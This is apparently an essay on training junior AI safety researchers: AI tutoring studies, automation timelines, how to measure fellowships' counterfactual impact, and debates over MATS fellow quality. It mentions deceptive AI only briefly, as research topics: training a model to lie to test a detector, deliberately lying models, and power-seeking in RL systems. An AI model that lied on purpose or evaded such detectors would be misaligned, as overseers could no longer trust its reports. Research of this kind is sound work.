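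### What AI can take over from a mentor

A junior can use a model in four main ways:

- as a tutor that explains concepts, sets questions and corrects the answers
- for help with code, from finding one bug to writing a whole program
- to explain a paper and answer follow-up questions about it
- for comments on a draft or research plan before the mentor reads it

Models can help teachers too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people learning mathematics. Those given ChatGPT's hints had gains of 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those given no help. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints was not statistically significant. Course writers could probably let a model draft hints and solutions, then have an expert check them. Another experiment tested Tutor CoPilot, which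 gives human tutors live suggestions, such as a guiding question to ask. Students whose tutors had this help were more likely to master the topic, according to The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff*. A similar tool might help recent fellowship graduates who mentor newcomers.

AI may save mentors only a modest amount of time. The mentor in the earlier example has four hours a week, and three separate projects would take four and a half hours even if a model answered all the fellows' individual questions. The mentor could take a third fellow only if AI also shortened the project meetings, for example by catching obvious mistakes in the results beforehand.

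### Two trials of AI tutors

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor on 194 students in a Harvard physics course (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, Harvard Gazette, 2024). One group had a lesson with the tutor at home while the other worked on problems in class with an instructor's guidance, and the groups swapped the following week. The average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and the researchers reported that students had learned about twice as much with the tutor.

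A re-analysis of the published data, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), gives a much smaller advantage. The Harvard team had subtracted the same median pre-test score from every student's result. When the re-analysis used each student's own pre-test score instead, the median gain was about 30 per cent larger with the tutor, and final scores were 16 to 20 per cent higher, depending on which students it included. Only 63 per cent of the students had taken part in both lessons. The result is still impressive because the tutor was compared with a well-taught class.

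The tutor needed expert preparation. KQED reports that its instructions were to have students try a problem before seeing the answer, and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. Like a written course, such a tutor saves senior researchers time only if enough people use it.

A school trial had a less encouraging result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students during mathematics practice. The trial took place in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some classes used a standard chatbot, some used a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and others had no AI.

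Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the standard chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the hints version than without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while the hints group scored about the same as those who had never had it. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but there was no clear sign that students had learned more than they would have from ordinary practice. For both tutors, the practice grades alone would have given a misleading picture of how much students had learned.

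### How people use AI when they learn to program

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to technical safety research. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of producing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

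The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The scores differed most on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing those errors.

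They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
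| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

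*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall effect. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. About 61 per cent of the AI users used it mainly as a tutor, and only 9 per cent mainly had it write for them. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor but faded for those who had it write the essay.

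The results may conflict because people used the time they saved differently. Contractor and Reyes told students that their payment depended on how well they did, and the AI users spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible. A fellow with 12 weeks to produce a result is under similar pressure and may learn less from AI than a student with time to spare.

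Asking for answers may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In one, people practised fractions with or without a GPT-5 assistant, then did three problems without AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of these problems and skipped 13 per cent. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, close to the results of those who had practised without AI. The practice lasted only about 15 minutes. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem, so a researcher with a career at stake might well persist for longer.

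These studies suggest that AI helps people learn when they still do the thinking they are trying to learn, and harms learning when it does that thinking for them. This is not firmly established. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the field, points out that only three of the experiments randomly assigned the kind of help people got, and none could assign how they used it. The school trial is the best evidence because the researchers chose who got hints.

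### Rules for a training programme

An organiser doesn't have to wait for better evidence, because a few cheap rules would prevent the worst uses:

1. Ask fellows to try first. They should write down their own answer, plan or predicted result before they ask a model. AI can then comment on their attempt. In one trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved substantially.
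2. While fellows are learning a method, set the programme's AI tools to give hints and explanations, but let them give direct advice too. In another trial in Fan's review, students who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who got specific suggestions. A mixture worked best.
3. Have fellows build a small version by hand before an AI agent builds the large one. BlueDot's advice to leave the coding to AI is sensible in a 30-hour project course for people who can already program. It would be bad advice for someone who can't yet tell when the code is wrong.
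4. Use the time AI saves for another experiment or more reading. If the programme simply sets tighter deadlines, fellows will have more reason to hand over the thinking.
5. Have fellows write their own first drafts and keep them. In a trial with law students, described in American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, using AI early on helped students understand the rules, but stronger writers sometimes made their work worse when they revised it with AI.
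6. Test understanding without AI, with someone watching. Every two weeks, a research manager or another fellow could choose part of the project's code, add a mistake, and ask its author to find it and explain the rest.

Supervision matters in these tests because people often use AI when they have been told not to. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the group told not to use AI did so anyway, and clearer warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) shows how misleading unsupervised tests can be. After ChatGPT came out, students' performance on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve, relative to other problems, fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

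### How far these results apply to research

Nobody seems to have tested AI tutoring on people who are learning to do research. The experiments above mostly lasted less than a day and used questions with known answers. An AI physics tutor can work from the instructor's notes, but there are no such notes for an experiment nobody has run. AI can probably save mentors much of the time they spend helping with programming and background reading, but there is little evidence about whether it can teach someone to choose a good research question or abandon a bad one.

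The closest study to an apprenticeship followed patent lawyers. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor registered a trial of an AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, along with training in how to use it. The Signal, a newsletter, reports the results for 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. After three months, lawyers who had used the tool performed better when working without it than lawyers who hadn't used it, by a modest but useful 0.32 standard deviations. The lasting benefit went to senior lawyers, while some juniors did better and others did worse. The researchers thought people may need a foundation of expertise before AI help leads to lasting skill.

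If this is also true of research, AI will be a better teacher for someone with a PhD in another field than for a beginner. The evidence from surgery, which people also learn under a master, is slightly more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants and found slightly better skills with AI tutoring, though with low certainty.

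Most of these trials used models from 2023 or 2024. Current models explain things better and can often usefully criticize an experimental plan, so a new trial might find larger benefits. But current models can also do a whole project while the fellow watches. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, which don't require users to work out what to ask.

A large fellowship could test this by randomly giving half of 120 fellows a hints-only assistant for the first month, letting the others use any tool, and then testing everyone without AI. With 60 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which is smaller than the 0.74 that Shen and Tamkin found.

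### Whether employers will still need juniors

Employers told MATS in the 2025 interviews that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. Seniors notice when a model has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and somebody has to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable.

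This appears to contradict earlier research. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and writing in which less experienced workers gained most from AI. But juniors and seniors in those studies did the same tasks. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that in real firms juniors do more of the routine work that AI can take over. Lichtinger and a co-author found that after firms adopt generative AI, their junior employment falls sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changes. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, though AI is only one possible cause of the rise.

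The prediction also affects which juniors to train. In a comment on the 2025 interviews, MATS said labs still want Iterators, who run experiments quickly, but admit that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who open new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years. Running experiments well may still get someone a first job in 2027, but it is a poor basis for a career. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts deserve some caution.

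Employers who replace juniors with AI could save money but leave the field worse off. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that AI is taking over the routine work that used to train future experts. In the starting case of the earlier growth model, hiring half as many juniors would cut the safety field's growth from 16 per cent a year to about 8, if the same share became senior. No single employer has much reason to prevent this slowdown, since the juniors it trains may well leave. Funders who want more senior researchers in the 2030s may therefore have to pay for junior posts that employers no longer think worthwhile.

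### How the timing of automation affects training

Whether the field will need those seniors depends on how soon AI can replace them too. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a summary in which Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

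Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while his debate opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50 per cent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that weak learning ability still limits what current models can do in ordinary jobs.

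The two dates are for different events. Full automation includes physical work and every other kind of job, so AI research could be automated well before 2040 even if Erdil is right. They are still useful as an early and a late case for someone choosing between a three-month fellowship and a five-year PhD, both starting in September 2027:

| Training | Finishes | Working time before late 2028 | Working time before 2040 |
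|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship | December 2027 | about 1 year | about 12 years |
| Five-year PhD | September 2032 | none | about 7 years |

In the early case, a PhD would end almost four years too late. Even the fellowship would be a close call, because a fellow who took a 12-month extension would finish in December 2028. Training would then be worthwhile mainly for the research juniors did while learning. Training future supervisors would be pointless if it takes four years. In the late case, a PhD would leave plenty of time for useful work.

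Most people should give both cases some weight. If p is the probability of the early case, a PhD is the better choice only if it makes someone more productive each year by at least this factor:

break-even factor = (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 12) / ((1 − p) × 7)

The factor is 1.7 if the early case is impossible, 1.9 if it has a 50 per cent chance, and 3.0 if it has a 90 per cent chance. So moderate disagreements about timing matter less to this choice than they might seem to. Someone who thinks a PhD would double their yearly output should prefer it even if the early case has a 50 per cent chance.

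The calculation makes several crude assumptions. It leaves out research done during the PhD and assumes the fellow would find a job straight away, which many don't. It also treats every year of work as equally valuable, so the case for the fellowship is stronger for people who think the last years before very capable AI matter most. A reasonable compromise is to start with a short programme, then decide on a PhD after another year of evidence about AI progress. Funders could also pay for training in stages.

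Kairos and Constellation think training juniors is worthwhile even if less than three years remain, because motivated people can learn quickly. They make this case for generalist programmes and are less optimistic about training researchers. They see smaller returns from additional researchers outside the top 10 per cent, and think AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

### Whether AI labour matters more than headcount

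If AI systems do most of the research, the balance between safety and capabilities will depend less on how many people each field has and more on how much AI labour each can use. Imagine 5,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 5 to 1. Now suppose AI systems do the work of another 45,000 people in capabilities research and another 1,000 in safety. The ratio becomes 50,000 to 2,000, or 25 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how different the options would be:

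- Training 500 more safety researchers would reduce the ratio to 20 to 1.
- Moving 5 per cent of the AI labour in capabilities research to safety would reduce it to about 11 to 1.

The labs are well placed to get most of this labour. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Patel (no relation) in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Persuading a lab to commit a fixed share of its computing power to safety might therefore do more than any fellowship. Safety groups outside the labs could also ask donors for much larger computing budgets.

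The main objection is that more AI labour helps only if someone can tell whether the results are right. Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in areas where people can check the answer, such as mathematics. Some safety work can also be checked. For example, a researcher can train a model to lie and count how often a detector catches it. It is much harder to check whether a new model would behave well in an untested situation, and the AI doing the research might have the same faults as the model it was studying. People with good judgement would then be even scarcer, and training them would become more valuable.

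A funder could test how much mentors still value junior labour by offering 20 of them a choice between a fellow and AI credits worth the fellow's stipend and compute, and asking what they would do with each. If most preferred the credits, a fellow's research output would no longer be a good reason to fund the place, and the funder would have to justify it by what the fellow might be able to do several years later.

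## Judging whether a training programme added researchers

A funder who pays for a fellowship to gain a researcher needs to know whether the fellow would have become one anyway. Programmes usually answer with a placement rate, the share of graduates who now work on AI safety. But this rate can be high even if the programme changed nobody's career, because selective programmes look for people who are able and eager to work on safety, and many of those people would have found another way into the field.

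Fellows' answers suggest this is a real problem. In a MATS alumni survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people willing to do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without one.

### What programmes know about their graduates

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded a safety organisation.

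In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, which makes 78 per cent in total. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked on safety, and 90 per cent if all of them did. The lower figure is very unlikely, but people with good news are probably more willing to fill in a survey. For this reason, MATS advised readers to treat the results of a later survey, from 2025, as an upper bound.

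The 2024 survey also covered the programme's counterfactual effect, meaning what changed compared with what would have happened without it. Kidd wrote in a reply to Thomas-Walters that 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many people chose "probably". Another 10 per cent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by between one and six months.

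For other programmes, the main source is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers more than 600 past and current fellows from nine fellowships. Clay's figure for those still in AI safety was also about 80 per cent, but he worked quickly, extracting the data with AI tools and judging who counted without a formal definition. He called the result directional. About a third of the profiles were from MATS, so the agreement with MATS's own figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

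BlueDot Impact investigated one of its courses more thoroughly. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* describes how staff looked up the 342 participants on LinkedIn and personal websites, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start of the course. (BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.)

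BlueDot didn't claim credit for the whole increase of 105 people. Only 20 of them had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 were already interested, and BlueDot thinks it helped them make progress sooner.

This is better evidence than asking alumni to guess, because BlueDot could check what people had planned before the course. But there is no comparison with similar people who didn't take it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety even without the course. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have wanted a safety job for years without getting one.

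### What each added researcher costs

A funder can turn these shares into a cost:

cost per added researcher = cost per trainee ÷ (share in the field with the programme − share in the field without it)

Suppose a fellowship costs $40,000 per person, 80 per cent of fellows end up working on safety, and 50 per cent would have done so anyway. It adds 30 researchers for every 100 fellows, so each one costs $40,000 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or about $133,000. All three inputs are assumptions. The first two are fairly easy to replace with real figures, but the answer depends heavily on the third:

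| Share who would have entered anyway | Researchers added per 100 fellows | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | $67,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $100,000 |
| 50% | 30 | $133,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $200,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $400,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $800,000 |

Stricter selection can therefore raise both the placement rate and the cost per added researcher. If a programme raised its placement rate from 80 to 90 per cent by choosing people of whom 75 per cent would have entered the field anyway, each added researcher would cost $267,000, twice as much as before.

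The evidence on the third input is only rough. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done that winter instead. Twenty-four per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent mentioned it with one, and 21 per cent mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent would have considered independent alignment research. But the question covered only that winter. Someone who took a job at a technology company might have moved into safety a year later, and someone who started doing research alone might have given up.

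BlueDot's course cost £440 per student, according to *2022 AI alignment course*, a summary of the study. If the course caused the whole increase of 105 people, each one cost about £1,400. If it added only the 20, each cost about £7,500. Even £7,500 looks very cheap, but the £440 doesn't include the further training that many of these people probably needed before they got a job. Clay found that more than 10 per cent of fellows did another fellowship after the one he was studying. If BlueDot, ARENA and MATS all report the same person as a success, a funder who adds up their results will count one researcher three times.

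The formula also leaves out the value of getting people into the field sooner, which Kidd calls the main goal of MATS. One reason Kidd has given, besides the shortage of mentors, is that many of the proficient people MATS rejects can't find anything better to do, and that working alone is worse for them.

The value of bringing researchers into the field sooner depends on how much time is left for useful work. In the example, 50 of every 100 fellows would have entered anyway. If they enter six months earlier, the field gains 25 years of work. The 30 added researchers provide 150 years of work if each stays for five, six times as much as the earlier entry. But if only one year of useful work remains, the 30 provide 30 years, and the earlier entry adds almost as much.

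The employer might also have filled the job anyway. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement makes the field larger only if the graduate would not have entered it without the programme and nobody equally good would have taken the post. If equally good candidates would have taken half the jobs in the example, the cost per added researcher doubles to $267,000. This may be a serious problem for junior research jobs, which often attract dozens of qualified applicants.

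The 2025 MATS alumni survey provides a little evidence on whether the programme added researchers. When asked how it had helped them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add something to the field, while a stronger résumé may only move one candidate ahead of another, although it does save employers time in choosing between them.

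Programmes could measure replacement by asking each graduate's employer, soon after the hire, who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if the graduate had not applied. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours, among the organisations she looked at, had come close to doing this. It reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

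### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed a place

Evaluators can reasonably estimate what fellows would have done without the fellowship by looking at applicants who narrowly missed a place. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that people just above and just below a cut-off were nearly the same beforehand. Researchers have used it to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

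The assumption is plausible for fellowships because nobody can rank junior researchers very precisely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly moved on the ten-point scale, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The senior researcher had first rated one of the two strongest performers below average. Applications to MATS also explain only a small part of how well fellows later do.

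An organiser could run the comparison on past rounds in four steps:

1. Publish the outcome and the method of analysis before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters suggests counting who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Take similar numbers of people from just above and just below the cut-off. At MATS, where mentors make the final choice, these could be the last person each mentor accepted and the first person on that mentor's waiting list.
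3. Ask someone who doesn't know who got in to look up each person on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. This avoids the problem of people not answering surveys.
4. Subtract the near misses' share from the fellows' share, and publish the result even if it is disappointing.

Applicants gave their data for admissions, so a programme needs either their consent or a documented legal basis to use it in a study. Future application forms could ask for consent with a checkbox.

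Most programmes are too small to do this alone. Suppose 50 per cent of the 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 were working on safety 18 months later, compared with 80 per cent of 63 fellows from just above the line. The difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 14 to 46. At $40,000 a fellow, each added researcher would cost between about $87,000 and $280,000. That estimate would be useful, but if the true difference were 10 points, a programme would need about 290 people in each group to detect it reliably. Smaller fellowships would have to pool their results over several rounds or with each other.

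Many near misses also join other fellowships or get into MATS on their second attempt. Comparing them with MATS fellows then shows how much better MATS is than the next best option. This helps someone choosing between fellowships, but it would understate the effect of having fellowships at all.

The method also doesn't measure a programme's effect on its strongest fellows. One commenter who selects participants for ML4Good said that it runs each bootcamp mostly for the best three people, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is a good reason not to credit a programme with everything its strongest fellows achieve. But a fellowship that brought in just one person who later founded an important research group might be worth the money, even if nearly everyone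 else would have entered the field anyway. Near misses are most useful for deciding whether to add places, since new places would go to applicants close to the cutoff.

No AI safety programme appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and SPAR, and found none had published a comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures. ML4Good then published an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next round.

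Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never shared them publicly. It may know more than outsiders do, but other funders can't check its reasoning. They could reasonably make a published near-miss comparison a condition of their next large grant.

### Choosing borderline applicants at random

Random admission would give a cleaner answer, because chance alone would decide who got in. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual and draw lots for the remaining places among borderline candidates. One commenter suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate showing that they reached the final group.

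Kidd gave three objections. First, mentors are volunteers, and the best ones will work only with people they have chosen. Second, a weaker fellow wastes a mentor's scarce time, which matters more if very capable AI is only a few years away. Third, the results would take too long, since MATS's most important outcomes, such as new organisations, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme.

The first two objections are strong against randomising a whole round, but much weaker against a lottery between applicants whom a mentor considers equal. MATS could ask each mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for their last place, then toss a coin. No mentor would get an unwanted fellow. If half of the roughly 100 mentors agreed, a single round might produce 50 or more pairs. The third objection is a reason to start soon, and to study past applicants who narrowly missed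 a place while waiting.

### When training leads to capabilities work

A programme can also lead people into capabilities research instead of safety. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter described helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, recruit at its AIRCS workshops between 2018 and 2020. His clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in safety work and left saying they would do it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there when the comment appeared.

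The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. He argued that a brief conversation can redirect someone's career, and that the recruiter has little idea where it will lead. We can't tell from a single story how often this happens.

Kidd replied that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. In the 2024 survey, one person out of 72 (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities, whether at a frontier lab or elsewhere. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the fellows in his data worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. People who leave safety may be less likely to answer a safety programme's survey, so the true share could be higher than MATS's figures suggest.

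A larger figure in the same discussion, 27 per cent, is the share of alumni working on AI safety who do so at for-profit companies, including safety start-ups. About 80 per cent of alumni work on safety, so this is about 22 per cent of all alumni. Kidd first wrote that 27 per cent of alumni were doing safety work at frontier labs, then corrected himself. The share at frontier labs must be lower, but he didn't give it.

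On these numbers, the fact that some fellows go into capabilities work is probably not a strong argument against MATS. In the earlier example, a fellowship adds 30 safety researchers for every 100 fellows. If it also sends two people into capabilities who would not have gone otherwise, it does net harm only if each of them does more damage than 15 safety researchers do good. Some fellows might have joined a capabilities team if they had never found safety work, so a near-miss comparison should count capabilities jobs in both groups. The risk is probably greater for courses that teach machine learning to people who have shown less commitment to safety.

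People disagree more about safety jobs at the labs. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, argued that all the scalable safety work at labs has made little difference to how safe their models are. He also thought working there pushes many people to understate the dangers of AI. Kidd thought the work had some value and wanted more people doing it. Another researcher argued that making ordinary models better behaved helps because a model that lies on purpose is easier to notice when models rarely lie by accident.

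Another objection is that the labs can afford to train their own staff, and one commenter asked why scarce safety donations should make recruitment easier for some of the richest companies in the world. A funder who gives no credit for jobs at for-profit companies can leave those researchers out of the count. If 27 per cent of the added researchers in the example took such jobs, the cost per remaining researcher would rise from $133,000 to about $183,000. That increase is substantial, but a ten-point error in the estimate of how many fellows would have entered the field anyway would change the cost more.

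### Whether MATS fellows have got worse

All these calculations count researchers as equally good. Habryka, the LessWrong critic mentioned earlier, thought the typical MATS fellow had clearly got worse. He estimated that half couldn't really explain the threat to human survival, and wrote that they lost interest when he talked about strategy. He accepted that they might be better machine learning researchers.

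Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows, replying that MATS had become much more selective and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had "consistently increased". A later analysis by MATS only partly supports this. The average mentor rating hardly changed over four rounds, while the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 was 22, 33, 25 and 40 per cent. That share may be starting to improve, but it did not rise steadily.

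The coding scores are even weaker evidence, since they don't predict how well fellows do. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in the summer 2025 round, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for safety knowledge and for commitment to the mission (a correlation of −0.33 for each). This doesn't show that good programmers care less about safety, because MATS may have accepted weaker programmers only when they were strong in other ways. But a rise in coding scores isn't evidence against the concern that fellows understand less about the risks.

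Habryka and Kidd were mostly judging different qualities. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he considered it an advantage. A mentor who needs someone to run experiments will give a high rating to a fellow who runs them well. Habryka was thinking about whom he would hire and who could help decide what the field should do. Fellows could easily have become better at experiments while getting worse at strategy.

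Someone who took part in both an early round and the summer 2025 round thought quality had declined slightly. The early round had more people who impressed him, but also more who were very incompetent. In 2025 he met some fellows who seemed never to have thought about the extreme risks, though most fellows were very concerned about them. This suggests Habryka noticed something real but exaggerated it.

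A MATS mentor in the same discussion cared less about whether technical researchers were concerned about extinction than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. But most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session looked shallow to him. He thought fellows had good career reasons to choose projects with visible results over months of careful thinking.

MATS could settle part of the dispute with little effort. The former fellow suggested a test without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek power. If fellows in every round answered the same questions at the start and the end, and markers didn't know which round the answers came from, MATS would learn whether understanding was falling from round to round and whether the programme improved it.

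### Whether the field can grow too fast

A decline in fellows' knowledge of safety could result from a programme's growth. One commenter pointed out that the first MATS rounds drew on people who had been interested in safety for years. Once most of them had taken part, later and larger rounds had to admit people newer to the subject.

Another commenter compared this with "Eternal September", the name for what happened to early internet forums in 1993. New students used to arrive every September and learn the customs from regular users. Then commercial providers opened the forums to the public, and newcomers arrived too quickly for anyone to teach them. Researchers also pass on much of their field's knowledge informally, including which ideas have already failed and why. If the field grows slowly, newcomers have time to absorb this knowledge before they teach the next group.

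This might become a problem if the field grows very quickly. If 10 per cent of researchers leave each year and anyone who joined in the past two years counts as a newcomer, a field growing by 25 per cent a year has about one newcomer for each experienced person. A field that doubles every year has about four. The estimates of 16 to 30 per cent annual growth for technical safety therefore look manageable for the field as a whole, though a new organisation or a fast-growing fellowship could still have very few experienced people.

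Kidd doesn't find the worry convincing. He argues that programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most talented people are still outside the field. He expects a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher got worse. He also notes that frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year without seeming to worry about dilution.

Habryka replied that filtering gets harder as the field grows, because people who feel unfairly excluded learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, or press them to lower their standards. Kidd had felt little pressure of this kind at MATS. A safety nonprofit may also be able to raise money for years without anyone discovering that its research is unimportant, whereas a company's customers eventually stop paying for bad work.

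Selecting applicants also takes skilled people's time, and more applications make it easier to overlook a good one. The case for fast growth is therefore strongest where newcomers need little senior attention and their results are easy to check. It is weakest where newcomers will choose research directions or train others, because their mistakes can spread to the people who learn from them.
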